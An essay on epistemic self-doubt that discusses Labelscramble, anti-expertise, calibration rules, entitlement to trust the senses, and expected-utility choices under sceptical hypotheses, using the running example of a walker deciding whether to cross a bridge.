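Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, thinks the instability is an illusion and explains why with an imaginary drug. You swallow a pill from a bottle you think contains aspirin, then read on the label that the drug is Labelscramble, which makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions in place of the text on pill bottles. If you trust the label, you must believe you took a drug that makes labels untrustworthy, but if you don't trust it, you seem to have no reason to think you took the drug.

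To settle the matter, you have to ask how likely you were to see those words under each explanation. Elga works through three versions:

- You were certain beforehand that you would see those words only if you had taken Labelscramble. You should now be certain that you took it.
- You can think of ten things that might have gone wrong, such as other drugs, failing eyesight or a mix-up at the factory. All ten were equally likely beforehand and equally likely to produce those words. You should be nearly certain that something has gone wrong but give each explanation only about 10%.
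- You know that Labelscramble makes people see a string of 100 random characters, which is nearly always gibberish, while a mix-up at the factory produces the label of some real drug. Seeing a readable label is then strong evidence that you did *not* take Labelscramble.

You do not need to trust your reading of the label in any of these versions. You treat what you see as a symptom, as you might if you looked up and saw two moons. Evidence from a deceiving sense is therefore sometimes useful, and the self-undermining argument does not hold in general.

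But you can interpret a symptom only if you know which faults cause it. You know roughly what drugs and factories do because you learned about them through your senses. Someone who suspects that her senses have always deceived her must doubt this knowledge too. She also can't easily predict what she would see if a deceiver controlled everything, because he could show her anything. If he wanted to go unnoticed, he would avoid giving her signs of deception, so an obvious sign points to a deceiver who controls only part of what she perceives. Elga's reply therefore defends belief in a particular fault much better than belief in total deception.

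For Boltzmann brains, the reply depends on the disputed principle that you should think yourself equally likely to be any observer who has your evidence. Elga argues that your beliefs can be stable whether or not this principle is true. If it is false, you can believe that the universe is large and that you are an ordinary human in it. If it is true, you should doubt that combination, and compare how well your evidence fits a small universe of ordinary humans with how well it fits a large one in which you are a Boltzmann brain. Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2025) go further in *Why I Am Not a Boltzmann Brain*, arguing that even evidence that you have countless Boltzmann-brain duplicates doesn't confirm that you are one.

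### Doubting one's own judgement

An agent may also suspect its own judgement. Egan and Elga (2005) argue in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* that news that a faculty is unreliable calls for a very different response from news that it is anti-reliable.

A teacher who learns that his memory is getting worse should become less confident of what he remembers and give more weight to other evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, Egan and Elga compare a teacher who is 99% sure that a student is called Sarah with one who has allowed for his failing memory and is 90% sure. Each then overhears someone call her Kate. If he is ten times as likely to hear this when her name isn't Sarah, the teacher who ignored the news about his memory is still 91% sure that she is Sarah, but the other is only 47% sure.

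Evidence of anti-reliability is harder to take into account when it concerns one's own judgement. An *anti-expert* on a subject is someone whose beliefs about it are highly inaccurate. Egan and Elga imagine Professor X, a geologist, who looks up the record of a Professor Z and concludes that Z is an anti-expert in geology. X can reasonably believe this and treat Z's belief that a rock is volcanic as evidence that it isn't. Then X finds out that she is Z. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, quotes Egan and Elga's verdict that she "should do something about it", which means changing her opinions about geology until she is no longer an anti-expert. She could keep believing that Z was usually wrong only while she thought Z was someone else.

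Egan and Elga also prove limits on how mistaken you can reasonably think you are about a subject. A simple calculation shows why there has to be a limit. Suppose X is 90% confident of each of ten claims about rocks, and knows that she is. She should then expect one of the ten to be false, on average. If she also gave probability r to at least five of them being false, she would have to expect at least 5r false claims:

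5r ≤ 1, so r ≤ 0.2

She can't be 90% confident of each claim and also more than 20% confident that at least half of them are false. If she concludes from her record that half are probably false, she has to become less confident of the claims. At 50% confidence in each, she can accept that half are likely to be false, but then she has hardly any opinions about rocks.

### Why a perception can be wrong in a way that a belief can't

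The same limit applies to the walker at the bridge. She can be certain that her eye is wrong 95% of the time. But whether she thinks the bridge is more likely to be sound or broken, she can't also think that she is probably wrong about that.

This is because a perception can stay the same after she has corrected for it. If she knows that her eye is inverted, the bridge still looks sound to her even though she believes it is broken. She reaches that belief by combining what she sees with everything else she knows, including what she knows about her eye. Her considered belief already includes every correction she knows how to make, and if she discovers another, she makes it and her belief changes. Someone else can think her final belief is wrong while she still holds it, but she can't think so herself without changing it.

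The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves Professor X without a reason to change her mind. If she thinks only that she *used to be* an anti-expert, she has no reason to revise what she believes now, and if she thinks that she is one now, she contradicts herself. The objection seems too strong. X can reason that people who judge rocks by her method are usually wrong, that the method has led her to call this rock volcanic, and that the rock is therefore probably not volcanic. She can make this argument without saying that her final opinion is false. But Egan and Elga do need to explain how much her confidence should change. The entry makes this complaint about the teacher too, since the example begins after his confidence has dropped to 90% and never explains why it should be 90%.

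### The brain-state device

Raleigh's *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma* discusses a case in which changing one's mind doesn't help. Christensen described it, adapting an example by the philosopher Earl Conee. A neurologist knows of a device that makes people believe that their brains are in a certain state, S, exactly when their brains are not in S. She has watched many trials and is very confident that it works. Then someone puts it on her head and switches it on.

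If she believes that her brain is in S, the device's record implies that it isn't, so she should give up the belief. But if she doesn't believe it, the record implies that her brain is in S, so she should believe it.

Being less than certain may not solve her problem. Suppose the device puts her brain into S whenever her credence that it is in S is below 1/2, and keeps it out of S otherwise. If she notices that her credence is 0.3, she should raise it to 1. At 1 or 1/2, she should lower it to 0. No credence is stable under this device. But if the device always made the probability of S equal to 1 minus her credence, a credence of 1/2 would be stable, because it would match the probability.

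Conee thought that she should suspend judgement and stop there, even though she can see that her lack of belief implies that her brain is in S. The philosopher Roy Sorensen thought this was a low standard of rationality, and doubted that an attentive person could know both premises of such a simple argument without accepting its conclusion. He advised her to reject the assumption that the device works on her, however strong the evidence. He compared that assumption to "It's raining and I don't believe that it's raining", which may be true but which she can never reasonably believe. He did allow her to think that the device *might* work on her.

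This advice has an obvious drawback, because she has watched the device work on everyone else. Raleigh shows that she also cannot always follow it. His example is the thought "I am not in this total mental state", where "this" refers to everything in the thinker's mind at that moment, including the thought itself. Let M be the state she would be in if she believed it. If she believes it, she is in M, so her belief is false. If she doesn't, she isn't in M, because M includes the belief, so what she would have believed is true. She can work this out by reasoning alone, so there is no experimental evidence for her to reject.

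The walker loses nothing by ignoring Raleigh's sentence. She also doesn't have the neurologist's problem, because what she believes about the bridge doesn't affect whether it is sound. She would have that problem only if an enemy read her mind and sawed through the bridge whenever she concluded that it was sound.

### People who can't simply change their minds

Professor X can revise her opinions once she sees her record, but real people often can't. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that people like us are sometimes more rational if we consider ourselves anti-experts. A man who is terrified of flying may believe, every time the plane shakes, that it is about to crash. He knows this belief has been false on every flight he has taken, but he can't get rid of it. He is better off admitting that he is an anti-expert about turbulence than insisting that his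 current belief is an exception, because the admission helps him stay in his seat.

Christensen gives a case in which the person isn't sure what he believes. Suppose psychologists tell him that, like most people in his culture, he probably has a credence of about 0.0001 that he is the Messiah. At most a tiny fraction of the people with such a credence are the Messiah. So even if his credence is 0.0001, he should think his chance of being the Messiah is less than one in a million. He therefore disapproves of a credence he may well have. Christensen argues that an ideally rational person might be in this position too, because she would not be entitled to certainty that she was right about her own beliefs.

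The limits on self-doubt are therefore strict only for agents who know exactly what they believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, weaker limits apply to agents whose knowledge of their own beliefs is good but imperfect. These are limits on what is rational, and a frightened passenger may not be able to stay within them.

### Treating one's judgement as a thermometer

Your confidence in a thermometer's reading should not exceed how reliable you think the thermometer is. The philosopher Roger White and others have considered treating your own judgement the same way. On one version, your confidence in a conclusion should equal how reliable you would have expected your judgement on that question to be before you reached the conclusion.

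A pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport. She then notices that she is at 10,500 feet, where lack of oxygen can impair a person's judgement before she is aware of it. If pilots in her condition often get such calculations wrong, the proposal sensibly advises her to be less sure of hers, even though it may be correct.

The main criticism is that the rule ignores how well a person reasoned. Suppose Anton and Ana draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and only Anton reasons correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. Under the rule, each should be 60% confident of their own conclusion. The philosophers Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz prefer a rule under which both should be 60% confident of the conclusion that the evidence supports. But Ana thinks the evidence supports her own conclusion, so she can't follow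 this rule even if she wants to. Someone who has to act needs a rule she can apply without knowing whether she has made a mistake.

The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush proposed one that takes more account of the original judgement. It asks how often a claim like this is true when the person has *this much* confidence in it. If q is the claim, x her confidence in it, and PR an objective probability, such as one based on her past record, the rule is:

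P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

If your confidence in a claim is x, and claims of that kind turn out true with probability y when you are that confident, your new confidence should be y. Suppose a witness is 95% sure that the murderer is number three in the line-up, then learns that when witnesses like her are 95% sure of an identification, they are right only 70% of the time. Her confidence should fall to 70%. If the figure were 99%, her confidence should rise to 99%. If the figure were 10%, she should reverse her judgement and think it 90% likely that number three is innocent.

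The witness needs to apply the correction only once. She shouldn't look up how often witnesses who are 70% sure are right and correct her confidence again, because the records describe how sure witnesses felt before anyone told them about the records. In effect, she has treated her first judgement as a perception and corrected it with a second judgement. She can correct the second one too if she finds records of how accurate such judgements are, but her latest judgement is always uncorrected.

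The walker also needs a record that doesn't depend on the judgement in question, so she needs bridges whose condition she already knows. Suppose a doctor has evidence that his diagnoses are poor. If he marked each one "correct" whenever he felt sure of it, he would soon have an excellent record but learn nothing from it about his patients. He needs to check his diagnoses against post-mortems or a colleague's results.

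### Whether to blame the senses or the judgement

Someone who concludes that her senses deceive her has trusted her judgement over her senses, but either could be at fault. Christensen began his Messiah example by remarking that people are much more prone to think they are the Messiah than to be the Messiah. People may also be more prone to think they are being systematically deceived than to actually be deceived in that way.

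Suppose that out of a million people, 100 have senses that systematically deceive them, and 90 of these realise it. Suppose also that one in a thousand of the others mistakenly believes the same of their own senses. Then about 1,090 people hold the belief and 90 of them are right, so someone who holds it has about an 8% chance of being right. These figures are invented, but the result will be similar whenever real deception is much rarer than mistaken belief in it.

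A good test can quickly outweigh this. If the deception she suspects is an inverted eye, one bridge she knows that looks the wrong way favours inversion by 19 to 1. That raises the probability from 8% to 63%, and a second such bridge raises it to 97%. So if she came to the belief by comparing her eye with bridges she knew, she probably ought to trust her judgement. If she followed a long chain of reasoning, she should remember that ten steps that are each 95% likely to be correct are all correct only 60% of the time, if their errors are independent.

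Even a valid argument that we can't trust our senses doesn't settle whether to doubt the senses or the argument's premises. *One Man's Modus Ponens*, a page on Gwern.net, explains that you can respond to any such argument by accepting its conclusion or by rejecting a premise. A sceptic accepts some premises about knowledge and concludes from them that we can't trust our senses. Someone who is surer of her senses than of the premises can accept the same logic and conclude that one of the premises is false. The philosopher G. E. Moore did this when he answered the sceptics by pointing out that he had a hand, which he found easier to believe than anything they had assumed.

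Probability theory partly supports him. If a set of premises implies that a walker's eyes deceive her, the premises together can't be more probable than that conclusion. So if she is 99.9% sure that her eyes work, she must give the premises, taken together, a probability of at most 0.1%, however plausible each one sounds. If she finds the combination much more plausible than that, she has to revise her beliefs, but logic doesn't determine whether she should doubt a premise or her eyes.

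The Roman poet Lucretius thought that we should always trust the senses over reason, because reason grew out of them and would be false if they were. This is the self-undermining argument, so it doesn't count against using touch to discredit sight. The economist Bryan Caplan makes roughly this point about common sense, arguing that people show a common-sense view is wrong by finding that it conflicts with others more firmly grounded in common sense.

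The page warns that turning arguments around can be used to justify fanaticism, since anyone can protect any belief by being sure enough of it. Such reasoning can also be fatal, because an untrained pilot in cloud who is surer of his balance than of the turn needle can conclude, as Moore did, that the needle must be wrong. The reasoning depends on whether he has any right to be so sure. Moore had used his hands all his life in good conditions, but the pilot has no record of successfully judging turns in cloud.

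Someone else may also have given the walker this belief, and may profit from it. Suppose an enemy can't alter the bridge or the way it looks, but can talk to her before she gets there. If he persuades her that her normal eyes are as likely as not to be inverted, she has no reason to look, and she gives up the 4.5 she would have earned on average. If he persuades her that they are certainly inverted, she reverses what she sees and loses 4.5 on average, as much as if he had inverted her eyes without her knowing.

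In Patrick Hamilton's play *Gas Light* (1938), a husband secretly searches the floor above his wife's room at night, and the lamps he lights there make hers dim. She notices, but doubts what she sees because he has been trying to convince her that she is losing her mind. The word "gaslighting" comes from this story.

If the man would tell the walker that her senses are deceiving her whether or not it was true, she learns nothing from hearing it. She can learn more from how he reacts when she proposes to check. A friend who was really worried about her eyes would have no reason to stop her from looking back at the footbridge.

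## How to choose an action while the doubt remains

The walker may have to decide about the bridge before she has finished her checks. She may also suspect a deception that no check could reveal. In either case, she must choose what to do without knowing which of her hypotheses is true.

### Weighing an act across several hypotheses

She can still compare the expected utility of each act across all these hypotheses. Suppose the bridge looks sound. If her eye is normal, the bridge is sound with probability 0.95, so crossing is worth 20 × 0.95 − 10 = 9. If her eye is inverted, crossing is worth −9. Suppose she also gives a probability of 1/2 to total deception, in which the bridge and the river are a demon's illusion and nothing she does will affect what happens to her. Let k be the value of what happens to her in that case.

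| Hypothesis | Credence | Cross | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal eye | 0.4 | 9 | 0 |
| Inverted eye | 0.1 | −9 | 0 |
| Total deception | 0.5 | k | k |

Crossing has an expected utility of 2.7 + 0.5k, and waiting has 0.5k. Crossing is better by 2.7, whether the demon has planned bliss or torment for her, so she doesn't need to know k.

More generally, if c is her credence in total deception,

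expected utility of an act = c × k + (1 − c) × (its expected utility if there is no total deception)

The first term is the same for every act, and the factor 1 − c shrinks the rest of each act's value by the same proportion, so neither can change which act is best. Even if she becomes 99% sure of total deception, crossing is still ahead, though only by 0.054. The acts tie only if she is certain of total deception.

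An agent that suspects total, inescapable deception should therefore act as if its senses worked, except where it has a more specific reason to doubt them. The walker still has to allow for an inverted eye, because if the eye is inverted, crossing and waiting have different results.

### Reichenbach's defence of induction

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach used a similar argument to defend *induction*, which is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. David Hume had objected that no logical proof shows that induction works, and that any argument from its past success already relies on it. In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, Reichenbach accepts both points but thinks Hume demanded too much. A doctor may not know whether an operation will save a patient, but if he knows that nothing else could, he is justified in operating.

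Reichenbach takes the aim of induction to be finding the *limit* of a frequency. If the walker inspects more and more bridges and the share that are sound settles towards some value, that value is the limit. The world may be too disorderly for such a limit to exist, in which case no method can find it. But if there is one, and she always predicts that the overall share will match the share she has seen so far, her predictions will eventually stay as close to the limit as she likes. This follows from the definition of a limit.

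Reichenbach admits that other methods have the same property, such as adding a correction to the share she has seen, as long as the correction shrinks to zero as she sees more bridges. He prefers plain induction because it carries the smallest risk, but he thinks the choice matters little, since all these methods reach the same value in the end. This doesn't help someone who has to cross a bridge this afternoon, because after any given number of inspections, the corrections can still be large. For any figure you pick, some method of this kind will give it.

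### Wright's entitlement

The philosopher Crispin Wright extended Reichenbach's argument to perception in his half of *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies, 2004). He starts with Robinson Crusoe, who is starving and can find only strange, brightly coloured fruit. Crusoe has no evidence that the fruit is edible. If it is, he will live only if he eats it, and if it isn't, he will die whatever he does. Eating is therefore a *dominant* act, one that does better than the alternatives in at least one case and no worse in any. Crusoe can see this without estimating how likely the fruit is to be edible, but the walker does need to estimate probabilities, because crossing a broken bridge is worse than waiting.

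Wright reasons that if our senses give us access to the world, ordinary observation is the best way to learn where things are, and if they don't, none of our other abilities will do any better. So relying on observation never does worse than the alternatives and may do better. He says this gives us an *entitlement*, a right to accept something without evidence as long as we have no sufficient reason to think it false. Moretti, in *Problems for Wright's entitlement theory*, doubts that we have such entitlements.

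If we do have entitlements to trust our senses, the walker can use one to set aside the possibility that a demon she could never detect is deceiving her. But if the footbridge she has just walked over looks broken, she has a reason to doubt her eyes and can't claim to be entitled to trust them.

Wright himself points out two gaps in the argument. Even if our senses generally work, any of us might be dreaming at this moment. The argument also begins with our need to find our way around the material world, so it assumes that there is one. These gaps matter less to someone who only has to choose what to do. If there is no real bridge, she can't get across it whatever she does. So if getting across is all she cares about, these possibilities affect crossing and waiting equally.

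### Deceivers who make acts backfire

The possibility of total deception is irrelevant to the choice only if every act would have the same result under it. But a deceiver could punish people who trust their senses. Wright notes a similar weakness in the case for induction, since there might be disorderly worlds in which some other method predicts better.

Reichenbach has a partial answer to this. He says that if clairvoyance worked, we could establish that only by induction, and so by keeping a record of the clairvoyant's successes. Likewise, if following her eyes regularly led the walker into trouble, she could notice the pattern and stop, unless the first mistake killed her.

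If she can imagine a demon who will make her lose 1,000 if she crosses, she can just as easily imagine one who will make her lose 1,000 if she waits. If she gives both demons the same credence, they lower the value of both acts equally, and she can ignore them. But the credences have to match closely. If she gives the first demon a credence of 0.4% and the second 0.1%, the expected loss is 4 for crossing and 1 for waiting. Crossing was ahead by only 2.7, so this difference of 3 makes waiting the better choice.

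If she has just made both demons up, she has no reason to think either more likely, so treating them equally seems fair. That reasoning doesn't apply to deceivers she has evidence about. An enemy who wants her in the river has a motive to lure her onto the bridge, and a ferryman who wants her fare has a motive to keep her off it, but it would be a coincidence if the two cancelled out.

Very large threats cause a further problem. A demon who is a thousand times less likely but threatens a million times as much harm has a thousand times the effect on her decision. If she sets no limit on how much a threat can count, anyone can control her by inventing a terrible enough demon. She probably needs to cap how bad an outcome can be or ignore probabilities below some threshold, though philosophers dispute both remedies and any limit she chooses will be somewhat arbitrary.

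### Acting as if something is true without believing it

Working out what to do doesn't make it any more likely that the walker's senses work. If her credence in total deception was 1/2 before, it should still be 1/2 afterwards.

Wright and Davies include an example from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer in which it is reasonable to act on a possibility you don't believe. An insurance company offers you a free policy as you are about to board a plane. You should take it, because you lose nothing if the plane lands safely, and your family benefits if it crashes. But taking the policy doesn't mean you accept that the plane will crash, because if you believed that, you wouldn't get on.

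Wright returned to the problem in *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)* (2014). Suppose you have to measure a table but doubt whether your only tape measure is accurate. You can use its readings as a working assumption, but it would be irrational to believe them just because you have no other tape.

Wright had concluded from this problem that Reichenbach's kind of argument couldn't justify believing inductive conclusions. He changes his mind in the later paper, where he finds that trusting induction dominates not trusting it. If nature is regular, people who trust induction will gain many true and useful beliefs, and if it isn't, they will do no worse than anyone else. One objection is that people can't decide to trust something. Wright replies that we already trust induction, and we can still ask whether choosing to trust it would be rational if we could. This may justify a general trust in induction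 or the senses, but not trust in the tape measure, because there you have a specific reason for doubt.

Rinard (2018), in *Pragmatic Skepticism*, goes further than Wright. She describes a sceptic who agrees that we have no good evidence for our everyday beliefs but sees no need to give them up. This sceptic thinks that only practical reasons bear on what we should believe, and that we are better off keeping the beliefs we have. Rinard objects to acting as if the beliefs were true without holding them, because it would be deeply depressing to be really unsure whether your family and friends exist.

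Rinard's sceptic can accept a common objection to such views, that a belief's usefulness has nothing to do with its truth, since she already admits that she has no good evidence. Rinard herself raises a harder case for the sceptic, in which a teacher gets excellent evaluations one term and poor ones the next, but goes on believing that he teaches brilliantly. He reasons that since he is so good, trying to improve would be a waste of time. Rinard accepts that, given what he believes, he should keep believing it. But she thinks other people should still object, because his beliefs fit together badly. He trusts one set of evaluations and not the other without any reason for the difference, a fault that the sceptic's everyday beliefs don't have.

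A walker whose eye has just failed on the footbridge is more like the teacher than like Rinard's sceptic. Believing that the next bridge is sound might comfort her, but it could also kill her. If she is 77% confident that it is sound, she can act on that confidence without first becoming certain.

### When experiences matter too

Crossing an imaginary bridge doesn't take the walker anywhere, but it may still feel cold and frightening. If she cares about how things feel, different acts can have different results for her even under total deception, so she can't ignore that hypothesis when choosing what to do.

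Suppose she is 99% sure of total deception, so crossing is ahead by only 0.054. Suppose also that the wind on the bridge would cause her discomfort worth 0.1, whether or not the bridge is real. She should now stay where she is, because her doubt greatly reduces the expected value of getting across but doesn't reduce the discomfort from the wind.

The value of an experience can also be a reason to do something that would be dangerous in waking life. Suppose a man with a severe nut allergy thinks he is probably dreaming and has a slice of walnut cake in front of him. Eating it has a utility of 10 if he is dreaming and −1,000 if he is awake. If he is 90% sure that he is dreaming, the expected utility of eating it is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91. He should eat it only if he is more than 99% sure.

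Some illusions are orderly, such as a simulated world with consistent rules. In such a world, someone who walks onto a bridge that looks broken will fall into a river that feels wet. What she sees helps her predict what she will feel, so she should act on it even if she cares only about her experiences.

Schwitzgebel (2017), in *1% Skepticism*, defends a credence of about 1% in all radically sceptical scenarios combined, and argues that this can affect behaviour. By this section's reasoning, such a credence could change a decision only if the options were otherwise nearly equal, or if far more was at stake in the sceptical scenarios than in ordinary life.

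### How the stakes change the decision

Suppose the bridge crosses a ravine, and a fall is worth −100 instead of −10. Crossing is then worth 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100, where p is the walker's credence that the bridge is sound. This is positive only if p is above 10/11, or about 91%. When the bridge looks sound, p is 0.95 − 0.9d, where d is the probability that her eye is inverted. She should therefore cross only if d is below 1/22, or about 4.5%. With the original stakes, she should cross as long as d is below 50%.

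| Loss if the bridge is broken | Credence she needs to cross | Probability of inversion that stops her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 75% | 22% |
| 50 | 83% | 13% |
| 100 | 91% | 4.5% |
| 190 | 95% | 0% |

If the loss is more than 190, a single look isn't enough to justify crossing, even if she is certain her eye is normal.

Whether a person should trust her eyes depends on what she is about to do. If there is a 10% chance that they are deceiving her, she should rely on them to cross a ditch but not a ravine. Her evidence is the same in both places, but a fall into the ravine would be much worse.

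Higher stakes can also favour crossing. If a flood is rising behind her and staying means a loss of 50, she should cross the ravine as long as p is above 5/11, or about 45%. For a bridge that looks sound, p stays above that threshold until d reaches about 55%.

### Ropes, delays and tests

When a mistake would do too much harm, the walker can look for an act she can undo. Suppose d is 20%, so that her credence in the bridge is 77%. Crossing the ravine is then worth −15.3, and waiting is worth 0. But she can tie on a rope. She loses 1 in time and trouble by doing so, and if the bridge breaks, she loses only another 10, because she can climb back up. Crossing with the rope is worth 9 if the bridge is sound and −11 if it is broken, which averages 4.4. The rope is better than no rope for crossing whenever the chance that the bridge is broken is above about 1.1%.

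She might also put off the decision. Suppose engineers will inspect the bridge tomorrow and tell her reliably whether it is sound. If she waits for them, there is a 77% chance that she will be able to cross safely, so waiting is worth 7.7 minus whatever she loses through the delay. At the ravine without a rope, her best alternative is to stay put and get 0, so she should accept a loss of up to 7.7 in order to wait. With the original stakes, crossing at once is worth 5.4, so she should accept a loss of no more than 2.3. Accepting a loss in order to wait makes sense only if she will learn something in the meantime or have better options later. If nobody is coming to inspect the bridge, she will probably face the same choice tomorrow.

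Higher stakes can also make a test of her eye more valuable. At d = 5%, a perfect test is worth 0.45 with the original stakes and 2.25 at the ravine, where she wouldn't cross without it. But if the loss from falling is more than 190, the test is worth nothing, because a single look wouldn't justify crossing even if she knew her eye was normal. She would need better evidence about the bridge. If the loss is 1,000, for example, she needs a credence of just over 99% that the bridge is sound. If she knows that her eye is normal, and the bridge both looks sound and feels sound when she tests it with her stick, her credence reaches 99.4%, and she can cross.

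### Guarding against the worst case

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the act whose worst possible result is least bad. With the original stakes, the walker loses 10 at worst if she crosses and nothing if she waits. A walker who followed maximin would therefore wait even if the chance of a broken bridge were one in a million, and she would rarely reach her destination.

Maximin makes more sense against an opponent who will bring about the worst case if he can. This is why waiting was right when an enemy whose interests were wholly opposed to hers controlled everything she saw. But whether the planks are rotten doesn't depend on what she decides, so she has no reason to assume the worst case.

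She also has a reason for caution when she can't settle on a credence. Suppose she can say only that d is between 10% and 60%. One milder rule is to calculate each act's expected utility across that range and choose the act whose lowest figure is highest. With the original stakes, crossing a bridge that looks sound is worth 9 − 18d, which falls to −1.8 at d = 60%, so she should wait. If she could narrow the range to 10–40%, the lowest figure would be 1.8, and she should cross.

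Maximin also deals badly with total deception. Crusoe dies in the worst case whether or not he eats the fruit, so maximin rates the two acts equally, although eating is his only chance of survival. An inescapable demon creates the same tie in every decision, because any act might end in the same unlimited torment. A more elaborate version of the rule breaks ties by comparing the next-worst results. For someone who maximises expected utility instead, the demon only adds the same amount to the value of every act.

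The walker should therefore maximise expected utility when she has a reasonable basis for her credences and nobody is choosing the state of the bridge in response to her. She can still take ruin seriously by assigning it a large enough loss. Maximin is easier to defend when a real opponent controls the outcome, or when she has almost no idea how likely the outcomes are but knows how bad each could be.

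### People who may not be real

Someone who doubts her senses may also doubt that the people she sees exist. Suppose the walker sees a man in the middle of the narrow bridge and thinks she is probably hallucinating him. Shoving past him would save her a few minutes, and that time is worth 1 to her. If he is real, the shove will send him into the ravine, a loss of 10,000. She should wait for him to move unless she thinks the chance that he is real is below 1 in 10,000. Even if she is 99.9% sure that he isn't there, the expected loss from shoving him is 10, ten times what she would gain.

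If the whole scene is an illusion and only the real world matters to her, she gains nothing by hurrying, so that possibility should not affect her choice. The dangerous hypothesis is that the man is unreal but the minutes she would save are real, because it gives her a reason to hurry. She would need to be almost certain of it before acting on it.

Rinard points out that doubt also weakens our reasons to help people, because they may not exist or our help may not reach them. How much this matters depends on whether what we give up may be an illusion too. If the walker gives money to a beggar and both turn out to be illusions, she does no good but also loses nothing. But if helping him causes her pain, she will feel it even if he isn't there. Suppose the pain counts as −1 unit of good. If her help would do 1,000 units of good to a real person, she should give it as long as her credence that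 he is real is above 0.1%. If it would do only 5 units, her credence must be above 20%.

The decision is harder when she believes that harming someone would prevent something worse. Suppose she becomes convinced that the man on the bridge is her enemy in disguise and is about to cut the ropes while ten people cross. If she is right, killing him would save ten lives. But suppose people who form such beliefs about strangers are right only 8% of the time, the figure from the earlier invented example. On average, killing him would then save 0.8 lives and kill 0.92 innocent people. Someone who wanted the man dead might also have persuaded her that he was dangerous. She could instead shout to the ten people to stay off the bridge, which would protect them if she is right and only delay them if she is wrong.
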